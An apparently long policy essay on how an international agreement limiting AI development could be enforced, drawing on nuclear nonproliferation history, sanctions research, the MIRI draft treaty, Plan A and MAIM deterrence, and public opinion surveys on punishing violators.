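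The case of Abdul Qadeer Khan shows how hard it can be to tell whether a state is too weak to stop illicit trade or complicit in it. Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea from the late 1980s. A factory in Malaysia made parts for Libya, and dealers shipped them through Dubai. In October 2003, American and European authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television the following February.

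Malaysia seems to have lacked the means to stop the trade. The factory said it did not know what the parts were for, and Malaysia had no comprehensive export control law until 2010. Pakistan's role is less clear. President Pervez Musharraf denied that the government had been involved, but Khan later claimed he had acted with official approval. Either way, Musharraf protected Khan by pardoning him a day after he confessed and refusing to let foreign investigators question him.

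How a government responds when confronted may therefore be better evidence than what it knew before. The MIRI draft would give a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. If the Executive Council ordered a challenge inspection, the government would have to open the site within 24 hours. A government that let the deadline pass while trucks left the site would look complicit, whereas one that opened the site but lacked trained police would need help.

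This test would be hardest to apply to the strongest states. A challenge inspection requires consensus on the council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own companies. Most of the leading AI companies are in those two countries.

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004 in response to the Khan affair. The resolution requires every UN member, including states that never joined the relevant treaties, to control exports, borders and sensitive materials and to outlaw attempts by private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution on AI could require all countries to police private AI projects, but any of the council's five permanent members could veto it. Even if it passed, enforcement might be weak. Resolution 1540 has a committee that collects national reports and arranges assistance, but the resolution sets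 no automatic penalty for a state that does nothing.

### States outside the agreement

Some states would refuse to join. In a companion post, MIRI describes how a few non-members could unravel an agreement. Researchers might move to those states, members might secretly send forbidden work there, and companies free of safety rules might undercut those that had to follow them. The coalition would also have to monitor each non-member, and the cost per country would be highest while the coalition was new and small.

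MIRI mainly proposes denying AI chips to non-members. Members would stop selling them chips and chip-making equipment, and would check that nobody outside the coalition was renting its chips remotely. If the coalition included China, the United States and their close allies, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Chips already outside the coalition would gradually wear out. The plan would do little against a country that already owns a large stock of chips, so MIRI considers it vital that such countries join.

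Governments outside the agreement may still cooperate with it. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips but is not a UN member and belongs to few treaties. It has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI.

The coalition would offer other countries supervised computing power and technical help, and would pay part of the monitoring costs. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services, sanctions and possibly sabotage, with the use of force as a last resort. The research ban would apply to citizens of member states even when they were abroad, and researchers who moved to a non-member to evade it would risk arrest. MIRI also proposes paying for former AI developers to move into safer work, which would make them more expensive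 for a non-member to hire.

Inducements and chip denial could well persuade most countries, since few can afford to lose trade with both the United States and China. They are less likely to work on a government that wants superintelligence badly enough to accept isolation. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with states that pursue dangerous technology, but severe sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan also acquired them without joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many people still consider the treaty a success because so few countries have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues set a much stricter standard for AI, under which a single superintelligence anywhere would be a failure.

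The riskiest outsider might be a former member that had kept its chips. Under the draft, a state that withdrew would have 12 months to help neutralise its large clusters, and others could still act against it if it raced for superintelligence afterwards. But a government that left in order to race would have little reason to cooperate. When North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it claimed that its withdrawal took effect the next day, although the treaty requires three months' notice. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

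## Penalties for violators, from sanctions to military strikes

Five days after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the UN Security Council voted unanimously for sanctions. North Korea had announced the test itself, and no country with a veto wanted to protect it. Few AI violations would be that obvious, and the violator might have a veto.

### Who decides that a violation occurred

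In nuclear safeguards, IAEA inspectors report what they find, and the governments on the agency's 35-member Board of Governors vote on whether a state has failed to comply. The board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, the only body that can order every country to impose sanctions. Such an order needs the votes of at least nine of the council's 15 members, and none of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) may vote against it.

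A veto in the UN Security Council can end an investigation as well as block a penalty. In October 2017, investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) reported that Syria's government had released sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed several attempts to renew the investigators' mandate, which ran out in November. The next year, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to let OPCW staff identify who was responsible for such attacks. The members did not need the Security Council to restart investigations, but they still could not impose worldwide sanctions without it.

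Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council would hear complaints. If it found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to air strikes. Scher and colleagues suggest that the council could also refer its recommendations to the UN. But a case against the United States or China would fail there, because each could veto it.

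The draft avoids this deadlock by leaving the use of force to individual governments. Any member with "credible evidence" that a state or group is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to, could take protective action without waiting for a ruling. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards and could punish a member that had acted unnecessarily. The article on protective actions does not bar a council member from taking part in the review of its own attack.

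"Credible evidence" is a much looser standard than the proof a criminal court requires. How much proof a penalty needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Let q be the probability that the violation is real, B the benefit of acting against a real violator, and W the harm of acting against an innocent state. Acting is worthwhile if

q × B > (1 − q) × W, which means q > W ÷ (B + W)

If a mistaken penalty would do as much harm as a justified one would do good, q has to exceed 50%. If it would do nine times as much harm, q has to exceed 90%. In the earlier example, one alarm raised the probability of a secret project to 61%, which would justify the first kind of penalty but not the second. Two independent alarms raised it to 96%, which would justify both.

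The formula is alarming when applied to superintelligence, because a government that thought B was 99 times as large as W could justify bombing a data centre on a 1% probability that its evidence was right. A government that doubted the danger would apply the same "credible evidence" clause and refuse to act. The risk of nuclear retaliation adds to W, so even a very worried government should want stronger proof before attacking a nuclear power. The parties could avoid some of this disagreement by agreeing in advance on a separate standard of proof for each penalty.

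They would also need rules for secret evidence. Scher and colleagues note that intelligence services commonly forbid recipients from sharing their information without permission. A council might then have to vote on evidence that some members had never seen.

### Penalties short of force

A public accusation takes little effort and can prompt allies and journalists to look for more evidence. It also warns the violator, which might move its chips or find the informant. The MIRI draft therefore starts with a complaint to the suspected government, the Executive Council and the head of the technical body. This gives a government that made an honest mistake a chance to correct it without humiliation.

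Governments could next cut off the violator's access to AI hardware. Ending its access to rented chips would take effect immediately, and governments could restore access just as quickly if the accusation proved false. An embargo on new chips could stop the state from adding to its stock, but a state that already had many chips could keep breaking the training limit for years before enough of them wore out. Removing those chips would stop the violation, but the state would have to hand them over or someone would have to take them by force.

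Economic sanctions, such as trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans, can hurt even a country that needs no foreign chips. Under the MIRI draft, governments are expected to try all of these before using force, except in an emergency. That exception could apply to almost any well-founded suspicion, because a large secret project could exceed the training limit within hours.

### What sanctions against nuclear programmes achieved

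Sanctions have a poor reputation because governments that are already building nuclear weapons usually continue despite them. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this reputation overlooks the governments that never started. He analysed countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, compiled a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail.

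The US threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, after Congress had passed laws requiring them and Washington had begun to impose them regularly. Miller finds that from then on the threat deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes, but sanctions failed to stop programmes already under way. States that depended on the United States for trade or protection had the most to lose, so they tended not to start programmes. The governments that did were mostly isolated ones that sanctions could not hurt much.

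A made-up example shows how strong this selection effect can be. Suppose 20 governments would start a programme if nobody threatened them, and the threat of sanctions deters 12. The other eight start, and sanctions persuade only one to stop. The success rate of the sanctions imposed is one in eight, or about 13%, but the policy as a whole prevented or stopped 13 of the 20 programmes, or 65%.

Other causes, such as wider membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, may also have contributed to the decline in new nuclear programmes, but Miller's explanation fits both the small number of new programmes and the stubbornness of the governments that had them. The finding is encouraging for enforcing AI restrictions on most countries, because they have no frontier project and depend on the United States, China or both. It is discouraging for enforcing them on the United States and China, which already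 have large AI industries and don't depend on a stronger country for their economy or security.

Governments also choose whom to punish. In *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, Kaplow examined whether a state's treaty memberships affect what happens to it when it seeks nuclear weapons. He scored each state's support for nonproliferation with a statistical method that political scientists also use to place legislators on a left-right scale. Accepting stricter inspections is stronger evidence of a state's support than only joining a weak treaty that nearly every state joins.

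Kaplow found that states with higher scores were less likely to face sanctions or attacks on their nuclear facilities. He suggests that other governments expect diplomacy to work on these states and worry less about what they would do with a bomb. This may be surprising, since a state that breaks a promise seems to deserve more punishment than one that never made it. Membership may not fully explain the pattern, because states that join many agreements may also have better relations with the governments that impose penalties.

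Governments have been lenient about smaller breaches as well. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but Kaplow reports that they took almost ten years on average. In 1995, only 55% had one. Many of the late members had no nuclear industry, so the delays did little harm. Governments could not be as lenient about late declarations of data centres under an AI agreement, because a secret project might finish within a year or two.

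Kaplow's finding also suggests that a government planning a secret AI project could join every related agreement and welcome inspectors to its declared sites, hoping that others would give it the benefit of the doubt.

### When compliance brings no relief

A threat of sanctions works only if the government expects to avoid them by complying. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that the United States has repeatedly undermined this expectation:

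- Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 war, but the sanctions stayed, and the United States invaded in 2003.
- North Korea froze its plutonium programme for eight years under a 1994 deal, while Washington delayed the benefits it had promised. North Korea secretly started enriching uranium, and the deal collapsed.
- Libya gave up its programmes in 2003 for sanctions relief and informal assurances about its security. Eight years later, the United States backed the air campaign that helped to overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi.
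- Iran was complying with its 2015 nuclear deal when the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions.

This weakens deterrence much as false alarms do. In the earlier example, an expected loss of 40 outweighed the violator's gain of 30. But if the same government thinks it has a 25% chance of suffering the penalty, a loss of 100, even if it complies, its expected loss from complying is 25. Cheating then adds only 15 to its expected loss, which is less than the gain of 30, so the threat no longer deters it.

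Miller recommends consulting Congress early so that the next administration is less likely to abandon a deal, using export credits to deliver sanctions relief promptly, and not holding up relief over unrelated disputes. The last recommendation would be especially hard to follow between the United States and China. Chinese leaders would know that an American government that promised to lift AI sanctions might come under pressure to keep them because of Taiwan, trade or human rights.

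### Iran after discovery

Iran has faced nearly every penalty on the scale. After an opposition group exposed the Natanz plant in 2002, the IAEA's board took three years to find Iran in non-compliance, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges at that point and about 19,000 by 2013.

Sabotage slowed this growth only briefly. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly developed by the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds and destroyed roughly 1,000 of them by 2010. Iran replaced them within about a year.

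Sanctions probably did more to bring Iran to a deal, especially after the European Union stopped buying its oil in 2012. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage and gave up most of its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief. This only partly fits Miller's finding, since sanctions had failed to stop the programme but helped to limit it. A year after the American withdrawal, Iran began to exceed the limits. By June 2025, it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contained some 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity.

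On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and nine days after that American aircraft attacked three nuclear sites, including Fordow. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by one to two years, while an early assessment by its own intelligence agency had put the delay at months.

The strikes also left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and in November the agency still could not verify the location of the highly enriched uranium, which inspectors had measured regularly before the attack. A strike on a declared AI data centre could have the same effect, because the state would probably expel inspectors and might move its remaining chips to secret sites.

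Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions on Iran through a "snapback" clause. Once a party to the 2015 nuclear deal complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore ensure their return but not prevent it. Russia and China needed nine votes to continue the relief and got four, and the sanctions returned in late September 2025.

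An AI agreement could copy this clause, with penalties that begin automatically unless the council votes to suspend them. Violations would be more likely to bring penalties, but some governments might still refuse to enforce the penalties. Russia and China called the restored sanctions invalid and refused to apply them, and China was buying most of Iran's exported oil. The drafters would also have to specify who may invoke the clause. When the United States tried to invoke it in 2020, most of the Security Council replied that it had lost the right by leaving the deal.

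Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The MIRI draft would forbid governments from using protective actions to change a regime, seize territory or pursue wider military aims. Each attack would require a public statement of its targets and the conditions for ending it. These limits are sensible, but they would depend on a government already at war restraining itself.

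### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States could also threaten to sabotage rivals' AI projects without an international agreement. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence proposal from 2025, any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Their methods would range from secretly degrading a training run to bombing data centres. The proposal's supporters think such sabotage is relatively easy and that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

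MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. But nuclear retaliation responds to an attack that has already begun, whereas sabotage under MAIM would come before any attack, based on a judgment about what a rival was building. MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, since a rival has little reason to start a project that others will sabotage.

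For this to work, rivals have to see the project, be able to stop it, agree roughly on what would provoke them, and keep the conflict from growing into a war. If each condition independently had an 80% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be only 41%.

Outsiders can see a large AI project but not its purpose, since the same data centre could serve customers or train a superintelligence. Critics of MAIM add that a breakthrough in algorithms might leave no external sign. Supporters reply that spies can recruit a developer's staff or break into their computers. This is convincing for today's companies, many of whose employees have little training in keeping secrets from a foreign state, but less so for a small military project with carefully chosen staff.

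Stopping a project for long could be harder than interrupting it. An attack that crashed a training run might erase only the work done since the last checkpoint. Quietly corrupting the data or calculations could waste months if nobody noticed. Bombing a site with 100,000 H100s would destroy about $3 billion of chips, but copies of the model weights could survive elsewhere, and the developer might already have spread its chips over 20 sites.

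Supporters of MAIM can answer that a rival could attack repeatedly, but a long delay would require many successful attacks. If each one delayed a project by three months, a two-year delay would take eight. With an 80% chance of success each time, the chance of all eight succeeding would be only 17%, and the target would probably improve its security after the first attack.

Thresholds are a problem because no event in AI development is as unmistakable as a missile launch. Rivals could set a limit on training compute, but they could not measure compute well without inspections. They could instead choose the point at which AI systems take over AI research, but this happens gradually. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from a long period of uncertainty before human-level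 AI arrives, when governments may misjudge one another. She therefore suggests that faster development, the opposite of what supporters of a halt want, could be more stable.

A vague threshold can still deter, because a cautious government will stay well away from it. Nuclear powers have rarely specified exactly what would make them use their weapons. But a vague threshold also lets a government that wants to damage a rival claim that the rival crossed it. If both sides treat ordinary commercial progress as a possible bid for dominance, sabotage could become routine.

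Escalation would be easiest to control if the sabotage were secret and killed nobody, because the target could blame an equipment fault and avoid having to respond. But sabotage can deter only if the target knows what happened, which puts its leaders under pressure to retaliate. An air strike on a data centre in the United States or China would plainly be an act of war.

James Fearon, in the same Perry World House collection, contends that artificial general intelligence will not end nuclear powers' vulnerability to one another. If he is right, a country that falls behind in AI can still deter an attack with its nuclear weapons, so it would have less reason to risk a war by bombing its rival's data centres, and MAIM's threat would be less credible. If he is wrong, and superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, the threat would be more credible, but the leading country would also have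 more to gain from continuing to develop its AI.

MAIM is therefore most plausible as a deterrent while a country is slowly and visibly building a huge data centre. It is a weak deterrent against a small secret project, or against a country that already has the hardware and needs only a few more months.

### Two ways to organise the threat

The MIRI draft and the AI Futures Project's Plan A both combine the threat of sabotage with inspections, which would make rival projects and thresholds much clearer than under MAIM alone. The two proposals differ mainly in whether governments would prepare the means of destruction in advance.

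Under the MIRI draft, chips would stay in monitored sites, and governments would use ordinary sanctions and military forces against a violator. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified protective action. Scher and colleagues say the threat should be explicit because it is central to the agreement and because a government might wrongly believe that reckless development would benefit it. They expect leaders who understood the danger to be willing to use limited force. This is probably true of leaders who fully shared MIRI's view, but an agreement might also have to rely on leaders who joined for other reasons.

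The AI Futures Project's Plan A has governments deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction". As Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China would accept a similar risk by placing its data centres in Canada. The blogger Zvi calls this a version of MAIM in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

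| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Monitored sites, including the violator's own territory | Sites within easy reach of the rival |
| How others stop them | Sanctions, then sabotage, seizure or strikes | Withholding the messages, or destroying the sites |
| How soon it works | Sanctions may take years; strikes take hours or days | Soon after the last message expires |
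| Cost to the government that acts | Lost trade and a risk of war | Probably the loss of its own data centres |
| Effect on a secret site | Governments can attack it once they find it | None directly |

Plan A's arrangement mainly defends against the deal openly collapsing. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's writers, rates collapse as a bigger and more neglected risk than secret projects. The plan lets countries keep adding chips while they hold back AI capabilities. Forethought compares this growing stock to dry tinder, because a country could use all of it at once to race towards superintelligence if the deal broke down.

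How much the accumulated chips matter depends on what would have happened without a deal. If extinction from AI was already 99% likely, Forethought argues, an explosion of AI progress 100 times as fast could hardly raise the risk. But if the risk was only 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented such an explosion, the chips could raise the risk dramatically. The ability to destroy them is therefore central to the plan.

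Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that vulnerable data centres may make a crisis more dangerous. Nuclear deterrence is relatively stable because enough weapons would survive a first attack to retaliate, so neither side has to hurry. Data centres near a rival's border would not survive an attack, so a government that feared losing them might use them quickly, seize the rival's sites, or destroy those sites during a false alarm. Friedman also complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests.

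Even a small risk of error would add up. If each side had a 1% chance every year of wrongly triggering the destruction, the chance of at least one such mistake between 2029 and 2040 would be about 20%. A mistake could destroy $1 trillion worth of computing hardware, assuming that the 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario were worth only $5,000 each by 2029.

Withholding messages would be safer than blowing up buildings, because the chips could start again once the governments had resolved a false alarm. It would also allow smaller penalties, such as stopping one data centre for a week. But a country that controlled the site might find a way to bypass the lock, so the rival would probably want to keep the option of destroying the site.

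*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project, objects that Plan A describes the monitoring and the mutual threat in great detail but contains no procedures for making decisions. Without them, officials could have the means to destroy a rival's compute within hours but no agreed way to decide whether a violation justified it.

Scher and colleagues considered measures for dealing with states that withdraw, including mutual kill switches, chips that need several countries' approval to keep running, and data centres in third countries. They left these out of their draft agreement and kept its deterrence measures minimal. This makes the draft easier for governments to accept, but it also means that using force against a great power would require attacking its own territory.

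### Nuclear-armed states and allies

Governments have bombed suspected nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's programme before the first Chinese nuclear test in 1964 but decided against it. Once a state has nuclear weapons, attacking something it considers vital could lead to nuclear war.

Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed nuclear-capable Russian bombers, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival. A government that bombed a Chinese or American data centre would risk starting a war over a violation it might not be sure had happened.

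Sanctions against a great power are less dangerous than military strikes, but they are still expensive. In April 2025, the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China raised its own to 125%. Both cut them sharply about a month later. The dispute was about trade rather than a treaty, but it shows that a large economy can retaliate against a country that penalizes it.

A great power can also obstruct enforcement by legal and diplomatic means. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, claims that China has accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using its national power to prevent others from enforcing the obligations. It concludes that AI regulations would probably put the United States at a disadvantage. The United States has also obstructed enforcement, by blocking appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body,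 which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A country that loses a dispute can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved.

Allies may also be protected from penalties because they host military bases, share intelligence or supply something their partners cannot do without. Governments that wanted to punish the Netherlands for an AI violation, for example, would have to consider how to replace ASML's lithography machines. Kaplow cites earlier research finding that American intervention weakened the conditions on International Monetary Fund loans, and that regional organisations were less likely to punish influential states for undemocratic elections.

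Dependence can also make an ally easier to influence in private. South Korea and Taiwan relied on American protection when they explored nuclear weapons, and both gave up their programmes under American pressure. An ally might likewise close a secret AI project after a quiet warning, and outsiders would never hear of a penalty. But the warning works only if the stronger country cares more about stopping the violation than about whatever else it wants from the ally.

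The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of its secret uranium enrichment. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Washington soon needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance, so it resumed the aid. A 1985 law made further aid conditional on the president certifying each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents kept signing the certificate until 1989, the year Soviet troops left Afghanistan. In 1990, President George H. W. Bush declined to sign and the aid stopped, but by then Pakistan was able to build a bomb.

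## What surveys show about punishing nuclear violators

In surveys, large majorities of Americans favour economic sanctions against a state that breaks nuclear rules, about half favour air strikes, and most oppose sending troops. Governments have often been lenient with such states, possibly because voters support nonproliferation but not harsh penalties. The surveys only partly support this explanation.

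Public opinion can affect *c*, the chance that a penalty follows a detected violation, if leaders pay attention to what the public thinks. Smetana and co-authors have tested whether they do in decisions about nuclear weapons, with British parliamentarians and American and British officials as participants.

Pollsters often fail to distinguish four attitudes: approving a rule, approving a penalty for breaking it, accepting what the penalty costs, and approving the use of force. A voter might agree that Iran must not have nuclear weapons and support sanctions to enforce that, but stop supporting them when petrol prices rise, and never want a war. She would be counted as a supporter of tough enforcement in a poll about sanctions but as an opponent in one about bombing.

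### Support for an agreement

In January 2022, the polling firm YouGov questioned 1,000 Americans for an experiment on nuclear proliferation. The survey mostly measured approval of an agreement rather than support for penalties. Respondents read a short description of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, including the American withdrawal and Iran's later violations. The first question was "Do you support or oppose the Iran Nuclear Deal?", and respondents could say they did not know.

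Each person then read one argument for the deal and one against it, and answered the question again. Four groups read about different themes: the merits of the deal, the views of allies, American security, and whether Iran was trustworthy. Support fell by 4 points in the group that read about allies and by 7 to 9 points in the others. Opposition rose by only 3 points on average, because many former supporters switched to "don't know". Supporters still outnumbered opponents in every group.

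The survey had no questions about what the United States should do to Iran for breaking the deal, or what Americans would give up to punish it, so it provides no direct evidence on whether the public rejects harsh penalties. The most relevant result comes from the group that read arguments about trust. One argument was that Iran's violations proved how easily it could undo the restrictions, and that Iran had not cooperated with inspectors. Support for the deal fell by 7 points in this group, but the people who changed their minds may have wanted tougher penalties, a better deal or no involvement at all.

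Another group read about the deal's snapback procedure for restoring UN sanctions, along with several other arguments, including that most of the restrictions would expire after 10 to 15 years. Their support fell by 8 points, but given the other arguments, this does not mean that they disliked the penalty.

The survey also included a question about an American and British plan to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines, which has raised concerns about proliferation. Australia is an ally that had broken no rule, so this question is even less informative about punishment. The respondents' ranking of five nuclear threats is more relevant. Almost half (48%) put the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries last, behind the nuclear capabilities of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Many Americans seem to worry more about particular countries than about proliferation in general,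 so their readiness to punish a violation may depend heavily on who committed it.

About a quarter of respondents (24%) changed their answer on the Iran deal after reading two short arguments. A public debate could change more minds or fewer. Politicians would repeat their arguments for months, and voters would know which party each argument came from but would rarely hear both sides equally.

### Sanctions, air strikes and troops

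The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American think tank, has asked about penalties much more directly. It surveyed Americans in May and June 2015, just before the Iran deal was complete. *New Chicago Council Survey Shows Americans Favor Deal with Iran* (2015) reports that 59% favoured the proposed agreement. If Iran committed "a major violation of this agreement", 80% would support tighter economic sanctions and 56% would support air strikes on its nuclear facilities. Sanctions were therefore much more popular than the agreement they would enforce, and air strikes had nearly as much support as the agreement.

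Later surveys by the same organisation found similar support for sanctions and somewhat lower support for air strikes. The 2022 figures come from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2022), and the April 2025 figures come from *More Americans Oppose than Support US Strikes against Iran* (Smeltz, Kafura and El Baz).

| Response to Iran | 2015, after a major violation of the deal | 2022, if Iran restarts work towards a weapon | April 2025, to limit its nuclear programme |
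|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter economic sanctions | 80% | 79% | 80% |
| Cyberattacks | – | 64% | 59% |
| Air strikes on nuclear facilities | 56% | 46% | 48% |
| Troops to destroy nuclear facilities | – | 38% | 35% |

Only the 2015 questions described the response as following a breach of an agreement. The others were mainly about stopping Iran from building a bomb. Even in the 2015 questions, bombing the facilities was closer to deterrence by denial than to punishment, because it would have destroyed what Iran needed to continue its programme. Sanctions are the clearest penalty on the list and the most popular. None of the questions tested support for a harsher punishment that would do nothing to stop the programme, such as keeping sanctions in place for years after Iran had complied.

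Sanctions also had support across the parties, with 87% of Republicans, 80% of Democrats and 73% of independents in favour in 2022. In addition, 66% of all respondents wanted the United States to rejoin the nuclear deal, which would have lifted some sanctions. Since 79% supported tighter sanctions if Iran restarted its weapons work, at least 45% must have supported both policies. These people may have wanted to reward Iran for complying with the deal and punish it for violations, as enforcement is meant to do.

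Respondents could approve as many of these measures as they liked, so the percentages do not show which they preferred. In April 2025, 83% also favoured diplomatic efforts to persuade Iran to stop enriching uranium. Many supporters of air strikes probably saw them as a last resort.

### Opinion in other countries

Sanctions on a nuclear programme usually need the cooperation of several governments, so public opinion outside the United States also matters. The Pew Research Center surveyed 21 countries in March and April 2012. Among people who opposed Iran's nuclear weapons programme, about 80% of Americans, Germans and Britons supported tougher sanctions, but only 46% of Russians and 38% of Chinese did.

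The true gap was wider than these figures suggest, because the 38% covers only Chinese respondents who opposed the programme. They were 54% of the Chinese sample, so about 21% of the sample both opposed the programme and wanted sanctions (0.54 × 0.38). The Jerusalem Post reported the 38% as a share of the whole Chinese public. Polling only people who already approve of a rule will make penalties for breaking it look more popular than they are.

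The same survey found that Americans were the most willing to use force. Pew asked whether it was more important to prevent Iran from developing nuclear weapons, "even if it means taking military action", or to avoid a military conflict, even if Iran might then develop them. Among opponents of an Iranian bomb, 63% of Americans chose prevention. According to Global Issues' *Opposition to Iranian Nuclear Arms Widespread* (2012), prevention was also the most common choice among opponents in 14 other countries, with shares from 46% in Lebanon to 55% in Brazil. In an earlier Pew survey, more opponents of an Iranian bomb were willing to consider force than were unwilling in 16 of 22 countries.

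WorldPublicOpinion's *Polls Show Support for Tougher Sanctions against Iran* (2012) came to a different conclusion. It reported that majorities in 12 of the 21 countries wanted tougher sanctions, but judged that the international public did not support force. The two accounts probably differ partly in what they counted. A 46% share of the people who already oppose an Iranian bomb may be the largest group, but it is a minority of those people and an even smaller share of the whole country.

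IPS's *Opposition to Iranian Nuclear Arms Widespread* (2012) reported that several experts had sharply criticised parts of the poll as biased. The question asked people to choose between military action and a possible Iranian bomb. It left out sanctions and negotiation, which most governments were pursuing at the time. The answers show which of two bad outcomes people feared more, but they are a poor measure of how many wanted a war.

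### Punishing allies

The previous section described how governments have spared useful allies, but an experiment on 1,502 Americans in December 2024 suggests that voters might not object to harsher treatment. Kiratli (2025), in *The Politics of Alliance Cohesion*, asked each respondent to judge five invented cases in which an ally acted against American interests, for example by spending too little on defence, buying weapons from Russia and China, or breaking American sanctions against a third country. The United States then either did nothing or responded in one of four ways, and respondents rated the decision from 0 (do not agree at all) to 10 (agree completely).

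Respondents gave doing nothing an average rating of 4.8, ending the alliance 5.8, a public denunciation 6.0, economic measures such as trade restrictions 6.2, and cuts in military support 6.4. Kiratli describes this as strong support for coercive measures. Respondents clearly preferred acting to doing nothing, but they rated the actions only a little above the midpoint of the scale. They also rated economic measures only slightly higher than a denunciation, which requires almost no sacrifice.

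Respondents were more reluctant to punish democracies. On average, they rated ending an alliance 0.56 points lower when the ally was democratic rather than authoritarian, and the difference for economic measures was about half as large. Neither the ally's military strength nor a formal treaty made a significant difference.

These results weaken the idea that voters are the main reason for leniency towards allies. Washington resumed aid to Pakistan for strategic reasons, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the public would have insisted on it. But Kiratli's respondents read nothing about what the United States could suffer in return, such as lost bases, higher prices or retaliation, and they might have been less willing to punish a strong ally if they had. None of the five offences was a nuclear violation, so the experiment is indirect evidence about how the public would treat one.

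### What people will pay for sanctions

Most polls leave out the cost of a penalty, but two experiments included it. For *Sanction Consequences and Citizen Support* (2017), Heinrich, Kobayashi and Peterson recruited 1,738 Americans through an online job site in January 2015. Each respondent read three imaginary cases in which a country had either invaded a neighbour or cracked down on a minority, and the US government proposed sanctions. The researchers randomly varied the expected results of the sanctions, including the number of American jobs that would be lost, from 100 to 55,000, so that they could estimate the effect of each feature separately.

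| Change in the proposed sanctions | Effect on support, on a 9-point scale |
|---|---|
| "Probably" or "certainly" deter the country from repeating the offence, instead of "not likely" | +1.2 |
| Make "meaningful" immediate progress, instead of "imperceptible" | +0.6 |
| Do more economic harm to the country | up to +0.5 |
| Might deter other countries too | +0.3 |
| Cost 10,000 American jobs, instead of 100 | −0.9 |

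The figure of 10,000 jobs is realistic. Heinrich and colleagues cite an estimate that 26 sets of American sanctions eliminated 200,000 to 260,000 jobs in 1995, or about 8,000 to 10,000 per set.

People were clearly sensitive to job losses, but a penalty that seemed likely to work could make up for them. Heinrich and colleagues assumed that each tenfold increase in lost jobs has the same effect, which they estimated at about −0.45. On that assumption, the 1.2-point gain from probable deterrence would offset an increase from 100 lost jobs to roughly 46,000. This offers limited encouragement for enforcement, because officials could rarely say that sanctions would "probably" deter a repeat, and opponents would dispute the forecast.

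The experiment also presented job losses as a national total, so a respondent could accept 10,000 lost jobs without expecting to lose her own. Workers in an industry that depended on trade with the violator would know they were at risk. Opposition from a small group with a lot to lose could matter more to a government than mild approval from everyone else.

Arı and Sonmez (2021), in *Human Rights Violations and Public Support for Sanctions*, surveyed 1,009 people in Britain and 992 in the United States in July 2020. They showed each person five pairs of imaginary countries that had abused human rights and asked which country in each pair their government should sanction. People were 4 percentage points more likely to choose a country if sanctioning it would cause low rather than high food price inflation at home.

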